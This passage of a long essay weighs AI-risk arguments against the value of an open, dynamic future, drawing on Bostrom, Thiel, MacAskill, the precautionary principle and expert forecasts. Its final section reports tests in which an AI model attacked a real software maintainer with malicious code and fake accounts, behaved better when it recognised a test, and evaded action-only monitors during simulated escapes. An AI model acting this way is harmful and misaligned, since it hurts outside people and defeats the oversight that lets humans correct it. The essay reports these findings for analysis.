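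On grey balls, Toner and Bostrom are closer than her criticism suggests. Bostrom recommends that anyone who wants to act on his argument start with partial measures. For example, governments could check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that fewer people needed their own machines. He also wants more spending on air filters and on monitoring outbreaks. A dynamist could accept most of this. But Bostrom adds that such measures cover only some of the dangers, and that general protection would require much stronger policing and global governance.

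### Would a surveillance state reduce the danger?

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that a world surveillance state, whatever its other drawbacks, would reduce the risk of catastrophe at all. He points out that states have caused the events that come closest to Bostrom's threshold, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of humanity.

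Tabarrok mainly argues that a government has to stay in power before it can prevent anything. A world government that tracked everyone would have many enemies, so it would have reason to crush dissent and blame unpopular minorities when things went wrong. It would also have reason to stop harmless inventions, because a society that stays the same is easier to control. New industries create rich and influential people who want a share of power, as merchants and manufacturers did in feudal Europe.

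He also expects such a government to look for dangerous technology, because weapons that frighten everyone else help it rule. Bostrom gives him some support. He suggests that a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons after countries had given up theirs, in case one of them tried to rebuild its own. Bostrom's Panopticon also needs AI that watches everyone and alerts armed police. If that AI were misaligned, the system meant to prevent catastrophe could cause one. People who wanted such a system as protection against dangerous AI would therefore have to solve much of the alignment problem first.

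A commenter objected that Bostrom does discuss the dangers of surveillance and never presents it as a cure for everything. Tabarrok agreed that some of his wording was sloppy. But his argument about incentives doesn't depend on that wording, and Bostrom could reply to it in several ways.

One reply is that his argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. He also says the system would make it safe to keep inventing. But governments would have to keep to that limit for centuries, and general condemnation is a poor guide to what is dangerous. In sixteenth-century Europe, denying that God exists might well have been an act that nearly everyone condemned.

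He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could lower the risk of tyranny if governments would otherwise rush through a worse one in a crisis. Higgs's history of emergency powers makes that plausible. The argument would be a good reason to design safeguards early, but a weaker reason to build the system early, because a frightened government could take over a finished system much faster than it could build its own.

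Bostrom's safeguard is to require several independent keyholders to approve each use of the system. Suppose five keyholders each have a 10% chance of becoming corrupt and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency. If all five must agree, the chance that corrupt keyholders control the system is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one blocks a necessary response is 41%. If any three are enough, both risks fall below 1%. These figures assume that the keyholders fail independently, so they would not hold if one political party won power in three of the keyholder countries or a panic affected all five.

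Robin Hanson replied to a draft of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He disagreed that the downsides of stronger governance are already well known. He argued that if Bostrom can imagine future technologies to find new reasons for stronger governance, people should look just as hard for new reasons against it. He also warned that "bad cases make bad law", since it may be very hard to weigh an extreme but unlikely case for more governance against an equally extreme case for less.

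Hanson also doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and said he had seen no data showing such a trend. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had found that assault rifles and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. Since 2018, AI systems have become able to find and exploit software flaws, work that once took a skilled team, so the earlier record is less reassuring than it was. Bostrom could also reply that a black ball would be a single discovery and might not follow any earlier trend. That is true, but it means no amount of experience could count strongly against his hypothesis, and a government could use the same reasoning to keep emergency powers forever.

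### Thiel on the politics of fear

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, thinks the danger lies partly in how people talk about catastrophe. He has spent several years lecturing and writing about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy gains power over the world before the end. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II Apocalypse Now Peter Thiel Ancient Prophecies and Modern Tech*, an October 2024 interview, he discussed two novels from the early 1900s in which such a figure comes to rule the world. Neither explains convincingly why people submit to him. Thiel thinks that since 1945 the obvious explanation has been that a tyrant could win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety.

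Thiel's example is a 1946 film with the message that humanity must choose "one world or none". Nobody would choose "none", so the slogan makes world government sound like the only option. Thiel would call the choice "Antichrist or Armageddon", because people who see that both options are bad will look for a third. He compares a world state to an East Germany that nobody can leave, and expects taxes to be very high when nobody can move somewhere with lower ones. A dynamist would add that its people could no longer see how a different system was working elsewhere.

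Thiel mentions Bostrom as someone who favours the one-world solution, with effective policing and less diverse views. Thiel is right about the policing, though he leaves out that Bostrom gives no final verdict. He is mostly wrong about the views, because Bostrom concludes that changing people's motives would be difficult and give only partial protection. Bostrom's Panopticon is meant for a world where people go on wanting very different things. Constant surveillance could still make people more alike, and Bostrom himself says it might make them afraid to say anything unusual.

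Thiel also thinks people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon, because nobody is worried about a world state. That was not true by 2024, and may never have been. Caplan had published his estimate of the risk in 2008, and Bostrom's own paper includes it among the possible drawbacks.

In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Thiel regards climate activists and AI safety researchers as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires", who help build the treaties and agencies that a future tyrant would need. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. That resemblance is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. His better point is that the theory closes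 the debate. If regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed, and dynamists depend on that kind of criticism.

In an interview quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, the columnist Ross Douthat raised another objection, suggesting to Thiel that a tyrant who used the fear of technology to impose order might rely on the tools Thiel is building. Bostrom thinks surveillance might become nearly total by small steps, as people accept each new form of monitoring because it is convenient or helps the police. Countries that rejected every global treaty and any world government could therefore still end up with a surveillance system that a tyrant could take over.

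Thiel does not deny that some technologies are dangerous. He told his interviewer, Robinson, that not developing them would be even more dangerous, because people in an economy that has stopped growing would fight over what there is and accept more autocratic rule. His warning about fear is worth taking seriously, but a danger can be real even if a tyrant would like to exploit it. Leaders can also exploit the fear of tyranny. For example, a government that wanted no limits on its own AI could describe any inspection treaty as the beginning of a world state.

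### The lock-in paradox and the long reflection

In passages from *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill accepts that competition alone might not keep the future open, because the ideologies best at winning wars and eliminating rivals would eventually suppress the rest. He concludes that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and he calls this the lock-in paradox. Popper similarly argued in 1945 that a society that tolerates everything may be destroyed by intolerant people.

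MacAskill would protect certain forms of free speech and encourage political experiments. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Postrel accepts part of this idea, since she wants a few general rules that rarely change so that many narrower rules can compete. But limits on the size of countries would need a much stronger enforcer than a law protecting free speech would.

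He thinks humanity would ideally go through a "long reflection", a stable period in which people were safe from catastrophe and could debate what a good society is. It might last many centuries, and people would do nothing irreversible, such as settling other star systems, until it was over.

Hanson called this a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 blog post. He argued that people make irreversible changes all the time, because many small choices add up within a few decades to something enormously expensive to undo. For example, millions of decisions about where to live and work made most American cities depend on cars, though nobody chose that outcome. To prevent such changes for centuries, a world government would have to control much of ordinary life, and it might never give up that control.

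In his later review of MacAskill's book, Hanson wrote that any power able to hold such a reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might itself lock in values. He thinks values would converge much faster under central regulation than under free competition. He also doubts that debate among experts has changed people's values much, so the benefits of a long reflection might be small.

Bostrom's proposed global institutions raise the same worry, and he had already conceded much of it in 2019. He could reply only that the risk is worth taking if a black ball is likely enough. MacAskill could say more, because a long reflection need not prevent every irreversible change. It could forbid a few actions, such as claiming other star systems or building AI that no one can later alter, and leave people free to change everything else. Hanson's comparison with ordinary life would then be much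 weaker. His worry about the enforcer would remain, although an enforcer with only a few actions to prevent would need to watch far fewer people.

A safe and unified world might also be a poor place to reflect. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, writing on Crooked Timber, discusses one of MacAskill's examples of an age when values were open to change, the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, which historians also call the Warring States period. Schliesser notes that Renaissance Italy also combined new ideas with constant war, and suggests that values stay varied partly because no empire controls everyone. He doesn't think war is necessary, since free speech and the division of labour might also keep values varied, but he complains that MacAskill pays little attention to the institutions that would do this.

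Schliesser adds in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) that rejecting early lock-in is not enough if one shows little interest in people who seriously disagree. Whoever organised a long reflection would have to decide which questions were still open and whose objections deserved an answer. They could settle the result through those decisions without forbidding anyone to speak.

### Entrenching a procedure or a result

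One way to reduce the paradox is to lock in only the means by which people change their minds. A reviewer in Prospect reads MacAskill as wanting to protect "meta-values" such as moral exploration instead of a particular political, sexual or religious morality. Similarly, a country can entrench a procedure, such as free elections every four years, without entrenching a result, such as permanent Conservative government.

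Germany is an example of how this can work. In March 1933 its parliament voted 444 to 94 for an act that let Hitler's government make laws on its own, even ones that departed from the constitution. Article 79(3) of West Germany's 1949 Basic Law was meant to stop a majority from abolishing democracy again. It forbids any amendment that touches the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states. A two-thirds majority in both chambers can change almost anything else, and parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times.

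The protected list mixes procedures and results. Democracy is largely a procedure for correcting mistakes, but human dignity is a moral value, and federalism is one of several reasonable ways to organise a country. The clause still allows a lot of change. It protects the division into states without fixing which states there are, and in 1952 three of them merged to form Baden-Württemberg. A dynamist can also defend protecting human dignity because it safeguards criticism. People are unlikely to point out the errors of a state that may torture or kill them at will.

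Somebody still has to decide what the clause means. In 1970 Germany's constitutional court voted five to three to allow an amendment that let officials tap telephones without telling the person concerned and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. The three dissenting judges thought the amendment violated the unamendable principles. Protecting the procedure has also meant excluding some people from it. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

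Germans could still escape a clause that turned out to be a serious mistake. It binds them only as long as enough judges, officials and voters go along with it. The Basic Law's last article also allows the people to freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about how much that constitution could change. Loyal AI could keep enforcing the same clause even after everyone had changed their minds. An entrenched procedure is therefore much safer when it depends on people's continued cooperation than when machines could maintain it without them.

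### Who would enforce a ban on domination?

A permanent ban, adopted by all countries, on building an AI regime that could dominate the world looks like the best candidate for entrenchment, since it rules out one outcome to keep the others available. But enforcing the ban would require someone to discover any secret project and defeat it, even one backed by a powerful state, and a single enforcer that could always do that would itself dominate the world.

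Countries could instead enforce the ban on one another. If seven equally strong powers signed it, any three that broke it would face a stronger group of four. This arrangement would fail if four of them decided to rule the other three, or if one power pulled far enough ahead. If one became ten times as strong while the others stood still, it would have 10 of the 16 units of power and could defeat the other six combined. Since AI might make such a lead possible, the signatories would have to limit how quickly anyone could advance, by inspecting data centres and perhaps capping computing power. Even a very short ban would therefore require a good deal of supervision.

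Countries could also build an AI whose only job was to block attempts at world domination, like the AI-enforced compromises that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Every country would have to be sure that the AI had no hidden loyalties and could do nothing beyond that job. If the AI also resisted all changes to its instructions, nobody could correct an error in its definition of domination. It might, for instance, treat a voluntary federation of democracies as an attempt to rule the world.

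The ban itself might be a mistake. If someone discovered an easy way to make nuclear bombs, perhaps only a world authority could respond in time, and the ban would forbid one. Bostrom says that, for his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else would also suffice. If general protection against black balls requires a dominant power, people can't have both that protection and a permanent guarantee against domination. Allowing changes to the ban after two votes held ten years apart would let people correct a mistake that did harm slowly, but it wouldn't help against a weapon that spread within days.

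### Keeping options open

MacAskill's later work pays more attention to what societies should do before anyone knows what the best future would be. In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, he introduced the word "viatopia" for a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers heading for higher ground, or to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can still get a good education. Unlike the long reflection, viatopia as he defines it does not require centuries without irreversible change.

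A dynamist might still dislike the idea of being on track for anything. Toner objects to plans that aim at a final "victory", and MacAskill thinks some futures are near-best. MacAskill's waystation fits Postrel's view better if people never have to declare that they have arrived.

The collection *Better Futures*, also from Forethought, lists several ways to keep options open: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing the use of space, slowing the intelligence explosion and making commitments explicitly temporary. Temporary commitments are the most direct response to the lock-in paradox. A fifty-year treaty could forbid countries to claim other star systems, and when it expired they would decide again with better knowledge. But if countries know that the ban will end in 2090, each has reason to spend the 2080s preparing spacecraft so that it can be first. A rule that continued unless most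 countries voted to end it would weaken that incentive, but it could last longer than it should.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more minimal arrangement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his "framework for utopia", people form whatever communities they like, including strict religious or socialist ones, and anyone may leave. A central authority protects communities from invasion and individuals from being held against their will. This is close to Postrel's idea of competing rules within a general framework. But Nozick recognised that a community might never let its children learn about any other way to live. If the central authority checked what every child learned, it would no longer be so minimal.

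The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows that countries can limit themselves without creating a ruler. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some of their claims overlapped. The treaty neither accepts nor rejects these claims, and it forbids new ones while it is in force. It also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and it lets the main parties inspect any station at any time. Antarctica has remained peaceful for more than sixty years, and no country has had to give up its view of who owns what.

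A similar treaty on AI would be harder to keep, because secretly breaking it might let someone gain control of the world, which a secret base in Antarctica could not do. An inspector can see whether a research station has missiles, but would find it much harder to tell whether a data centre is training a medical system or a military one. The Antarctic Treaty's method could still be useful where cheating is visible. For example, countries could agree not to launch spacecraft to other star systems, and leave open who may eventually own those systems.

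## Whether the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if its reasoning also leads to conclusions that its supporters reject. Dynamists have reason to suspect this of the case for reducing AI risk. Almost any invention could conceivably end in disaster, so if the mere possibility of permanent loss always justified restrictions, hardly anyone would be free to experiment.

In the strong version of the argument, any reduction in the risk of permanently closing the future outweighs any loss of freedom that would not close it. In the moderate version, such risks count heavily, but people still weigh them against other losses.

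The strong version implies that five hundred years of dictatorship would be better than a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of extinction. Its defenders could say that nothing else is possible unless humanity survives, but people can't do anything after dying either, and they still accept small risks of death. They will drive twenty miles to hear a band, though in the United States that drive carries roughly a 1 in 4 million chance of death. Humanity's survival matters far more than one driver's because extinction would leave nobody to carry on, which justifies giving it a very large but finite weight.

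### A collider, the printing press and frontier AI

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, a few critics feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Two of them sued in Hawaii to stop it. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied that cosmic rays hitting the Earth at similar energies had already repeated the whole experiment at least a hundred thousand times. The comparison was incomplete, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the planet, while one made by the collider might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop black holes made by cosmic rays and have still survived.

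The strong version would have ruled out the collider anyway, because the physicists might have made a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the risk the physicists calculate. If physicists estimate the risk at one in a billion, but their argument has a one in a thousand chance of being badly wrong, most of the remaining worry is that the argument is wrong. More checking can reduce that chance but never eliminate it. The moderate version requires the check, which required few resources, and then allows the physicists to go ahead.

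The printing press is a harder test. In 1515 the Fifth Lateran Council required church approval before anyone printed a book. Its members believed that heresy could lead readers to eternal damnation, a permanent loss they would have thought worse than extinction. Under the strong version, given that belief, they should have banned the press if this saved one more soul. The moderate version is not necessarily better, since a bishop who weighed damnation against the benefits of cheap books would probably have reached the same answer. He could not test his belief, and the press was one of the main ways other people came to criticise it.

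Noah Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, objects that people can allege unforeseen catastrophes for many technologies. For example, video games might absorb players so much that they stop having children, and universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have condemned humanity to gradually die out in comfort. If our ancestors had feared that farming would kill them, we would still be hunter-gatherers. Smith admits that no law of nature rules out a superintelligent AI killing everyone, but he thinks a species that never invents anything for fear of extinction is probably wasting its time in the universe.

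This is a very good objection to the strong version, but the moderate version can distinguish between Smith's examples. When people have fewer children, the population shrinks over generations. Everyone can see it happening, and different countries can try different responses. Even a population that had fallen by half would include plenty of people able to change course. People who worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, describe a disaster that might leave no time or no one to respond. They may be wrong, but their claim is more specific than a general fear of the new.

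### What is wrong with "better safe than sorry"

The strong version resembles some forms of the precautionary principle, a long-disputed rule for regulating new activities. Governments adopted a mild form at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatened health or the environment, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity.

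The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong forms of the principle give no guidance because there are risks on every side. Suppose a regulator holds back a new drug until its safety is certain. Some patients will die in the meantime, so the principle forbids the delay too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. In the case of AI, that last tendency may well make people worry more about killer robots, which many have seen in films, than about a gradual convergence of values, though a danger that comes easily to mind can still be real.

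The philosopher Neil Manson reached a similar conclusion by analysing how the precautionary principle works. On his account, summarised in Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), every form of the principle specifies a kind of damage, how much people must know about whether an activity would cause it, and a remedy. When the damage is catastrophic and it is enough to know that the activity might cause it, Manson calls the result the catastrophe principle.

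Manson compares the argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of hell outweighs anything they might gain by not believing. Critics of the wager reply that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, a ban on AI might prevent one catastrophe but lead to another, such as a plague that only AI could have stopped. In a passage quoted in *Final paper for PHIL321*, Manson therefore says that the threat of catastrophe can't compel anyone to adopt a remedy unless they also know that the remedy won't end in catastrophe, which nobody ever knows for certain.

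Turner and Hartzell point out that the obvious fix, requiring some evidence of danger, raises the problem of deciding how much evidence is enough. If the threshold is too low, the principle forbids everything, and if it is too high, the principle no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it.

Neither critic gives a reason to ignore small chances of disaster. Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money on preventing unlikely disasters, as governments do with terrorism. In a later book, *Laws of Fear*, he comes close to the moderate version, keeping a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks while paying close attention to costs and benefits.

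### Weighing the losses

A small calculation makes the moderate version more exact. Let *r* be the chance that the future closes permanently if nobody adopts a certain measure, and *d* the amount by which the measure lowers that chance. Let *c* be the chance that the measure itself leads to permanent control, and *L* the share of openness it costs if the future stays open. If a closed future counts as 0 and a fully open one as 1, the measure helps when

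(1 − r + d − c)(1 − L) > 1 − r.

The left side is the chance that the future stays open with the measure in place, multiplied by how open it would be. The right side is the chance that it stays open without the measure. The numbers in the table are invented.

| *r* | *d* | *c* | *L* | With the measure | Without it | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 1 point | 2% | 0.911 | 0.900 | Yes |
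| 10% | 4 points | 4 points | 2% | 0.882 | 0.900 | No |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 0 | 2% | 0.980 | 0.999 | No |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 0 | 0.002% | 0.99948 | 0.99900 | Yes |

In the second row, the measure creates as much danger as it removes, so its only net effect is to reduce openness. The measure in the third row halves the risk and has no chance of leading to tyranny, yet it still fails. It would fail even if it removed the risk completely, because losing 2% of all openness is worse than a 0.1% chance of losing all of it. In general, a measure fails if the share of openness it removes is larger than the whole risk it guards against. This is why the moderate version would not have justified banning the collider.

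The calculation measures every kind of openness on one scale, which dynamists may dislike. Someone who values liberty for its own sake might count a censorship law as a much larger loss than someone who cares only about correcting mistakes, even if the two agreed on every fact.

### How much of the future to count

The last two rows of the table differ only in *L*, which depends on how long a future people have in mind. A total loss of openness for 20 years would affect 0.002% of a million-year future, so the measure in the last row could be 20 years of complete dictatorship. A restriction that reduced openness by 2% for 20 years would have an *L* of only 0.00004%. The next table shows how much that milder restriction would have to reduce a small initial risk, after subtracting any danger from the restriction itself, to be justified.

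| Future that counts | Share of openness lost | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.4% | About 1 in 250 |
| Endless, but worth 1% less each year | 0.36% | About 1 in 275 |
| 1,000 years | 0.04% | About 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 million years | 0.00004% | About 1 in 2.5 million |

A long horizon therefore pushes the moderate version towards the strong one, because any temporary loss becomes tiny by comparison. It also makes the danger of the remedy much more important. Over a million years, almost all that matters is whether *d* is larger than *c*. Suppose a 20-year restriction cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 2,000 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. It fails, however little is lost in the meantime. When both chances are that small, people will rarely know which is larger, so Manson's objection applies again.

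Discounting, or giving less weight to what happens later, would keep the time horizon short. At a rate of 1% a year, everything after the first century makes up only about 37% of the total. But a discount that depends only on the date is hard to defend. At that rate, one person's freedom today would count as much as the freedom of about 23,000 people in a thousand years, though each of them would mind losing it just as much.

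A better reason to discount the future is that it may not arrive. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending the open future, it will last a thousand years on average. Anyone who counts on a million years is assuming that the yearly risk will fall to about one in a million. That may happen, but people who want to restrict freedom now should have to defend that assumption.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives another reason in *Don't Make Moral Calculations Based on the Far Future*, published in The Latecomer. He thinks people can guess at the effects of their actions over a hundred years, and perhaps a thousand, but that beyond this the possible good and bad effects are too tangled to count. He would therefore give no weight to the wellbeing of people in a billion years. This seems right for most decisions, though less so for extinction. We can't predict how a new tax will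 affect the year 5000, but we do know that if everyone dies in 2050, no one will be alive in 5000 to correct mistakes.

Philosophers have struggled to say how people should treat tiny chances of vast outcomes. In Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers to pay back an enormous sum if Pascal hands over his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a sum large enough to make the deal look good.

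Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* why this is a real problem. Suppose people are certain of a good future and can swap it for a 99% chance of one ten times as good. The swap seems reasonable, and so does each further swap on the same terms. After 2,000 swaps, they have about a 1 in 500 million chance of anything good. They must accept this, at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of something vastly better, or have preferences that don't form a consistent order.

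One way to avoid this problem is to ignore any risk below a certain level, such as one in a million. But suppose 10,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing everyone. Each could ignore its own risk, although together they would create a 0.5% chance of extinction. This should trouble dynamists, who want many independent experiments. It suggests that any cut-off should apply to a whole class of experiments, which would require somebody to keep track of the total risk.

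### Masrani's Popperian objection

In *Against Longtermism* (2020), the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani rejects this way of reasoning. He argues against strong longtermism, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended in a working paper. On their view, effects on the far future matter so much that people can often set aside what happens in the next hundred or even thousand years. They imagine a donor called Shivani with $10,000. The money would save about three lives if she spent it on preventing malaria. If the future holds a quadrillion people and $1 billion would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, spending her $10,000 on AI safety would be worth a hundred thousand lives.

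Masrani objects that the estimate for the malaria charity comes from careful measurement, while the one for AI safety comes from assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill also calculate that the same donation would be worth 100 lives if it went towards preventing a repressive world government. Masrani points out that the malaria charity would have come out ahead if they had assumed ten trillion future people instead of a quadrillion. He thinks anyone could use the same method to justify taking money away from AI safety, by inventing an even larger class of "super x-risks".

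Masrani also argues that the expected value of the future is undefined because infinitely many futures are possible. Critics reply that this objection proves too much. A die roll can also go infinitely many ways, since a bystander might shout any number while the die is in the air, but the chance of a four is still one in six. Masrani answers in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* that people use one in six because it works, and that longtermists need data or a physical theory before they can claim that their own numbers work. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, agrees that the evidence makes the expected value undefined, but proposes a way to extend expected value theory that would rescue longtermism.

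The calculation above avoids this difficulty because openness always stays between 0 and 1, so its average always exists. Masrani's complaint about invented numbers still applies, since no measurement supports giving a particular AI law a 1% chance of leading to permanent control.

Masrani's deepest objection in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* comes from Popper. Popper argued that the course of history depends on what people will know, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover later. Masrani also separates laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop at any time. He argues that climate scientists can look far ahead because they use physical laws, while forecasts of superintelligence merely extend trends. He fears that people who claim to know where history is going will feel free to neglect everyone who is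 suffering now, as some communists did.

Dynamists should take that last warning seriously, because present freedom looks negligible over a million-year horizon. But Popper's point about knowledge gives little reason to worry less about AI. If nobody can predict discoveries, nobody can predict that researchers will learn to control powerful systems before somebody builds them. Popper also allowed predictions about what will happen under certain conditions, and engineers make such predictions whenever they test a machine. The case for protecting people's ability to correct mistakes does not require anyone to know what the far future will be like. People need that ability partly because they can't foresee their mistakes.

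### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Premise 3 is that AI makes permanent closure likely enough to matter and that people can reduce the chance. If the estimates below are even roughly right, this risk is far more probable than the threat made by Pascal's mugger. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, tried to persuade one another. It later brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. AI Impacts, another research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

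| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date set | 5% |
| Worried group, Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |

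Opinions still differ widely. Grossman (2026) reports in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, saying that AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Grossman thinks such fears distract from harm AI is already doing. He writes that the US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. That is a strong reason to regulate military AI, but it has little bearing on how likely extinction is.

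None of these figures exactly measures the risk in premise 3. Most surveys cover extinction, while the dynamist argument also covers permanent tyranny and value lock-in, so the total risk of closure should be higher. The older estimates also came from people who expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to its tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But the institute found no clear link between how accurate participants were on such questions and how much they worried about extinction.

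An average can also mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates stressed this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which put the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 1% or 100%. The average risk is about 25%, although three times out of four the true risk is 1% or less. If people had to choose now, they should use the average, but if they could wait, they would gain a great deal by first finding out which case they are in.

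### Can such estimates guide policy?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using past impacts and physics. Forecasters have no similar past events or reliable theory for extinction caused by AI, so they are guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor think these guesses are often too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study AI risk.

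A good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore overstate the probability of rare dangers by a factor of thousands without anyone being able to tell from past results.

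Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader who commented on the essay replied that if nobody knows the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that good policies should also help if the risk is high. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities even for rare or unique events. A government that refuses to state a probability still has to act as if the danger were large or small, and its critics have less to examine.

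The calculation above can help us judge policies without agreeing on *r*. Suppose a reporting law would reduce openness by 0.01% and cut the risk by a tenth, without adding any danger of its own. It is worth having if the risk is above about 0.1%, and every group in the table of estimates puts the risk higher than that. A much harsher law that reduces openness by 1% and halves the risk is worth having only if the risk is above about 2%. The AI experts' median estimate is above that threshold, but the superforecasters' is not. The disagreement among forecasters therefore matters much more for severe measures than for mild ones.

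Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to a principle that many dynamists share: the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to require a stronger justification for a licensing scheme than for a research grant. But the belief that AI is safe enough to build is also controversial, and people who reject it can't opt out of the consequences. The principle works better when only the people who take a risk would suffer from it.

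### What the evidence from 2026 adds

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled the impact out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, because they think a system that badly misread its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They see deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can find and fix, with AI's help.

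Some later evidence counts against this. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, which gave an Anthropic model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In replays, it attacked no less often when the institute told it that the target was a real and unrelated person. Newer models attacked less, but they more often said that they were being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, passing the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well in an important job.

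In December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They can also better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. Other methods of oversight can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

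Incidents outside the laboratory may also be easy to miss. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses several from 2026, including one involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, and warns that similar events could go unreported.

For AI to end the open-ended future by taking control, it would have to act against people's wishes, avoid or defeat their oversight, gain enough power, and then keep it for good. The 2026 evidence makes the first two more believable. It bears much less on whether a system could gain control of a country, and not at all on whether people could take it back. The institute found out what its model had done, reported that no harm had resulted, and published an account others could learn from, which is how dynamists hope trial and error will work. We also learn very little from these tests about lasting tyranny or value lock-in, which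 could result from AI that does exactly what its owners want.

So premise 3 no longer rests on a bare possibility. The evidence supports a mechanism by which people could lose control, but it doesn't justify any particular probability of losing it permanently, and an estimate of 0.5% is consistent with the evidence.

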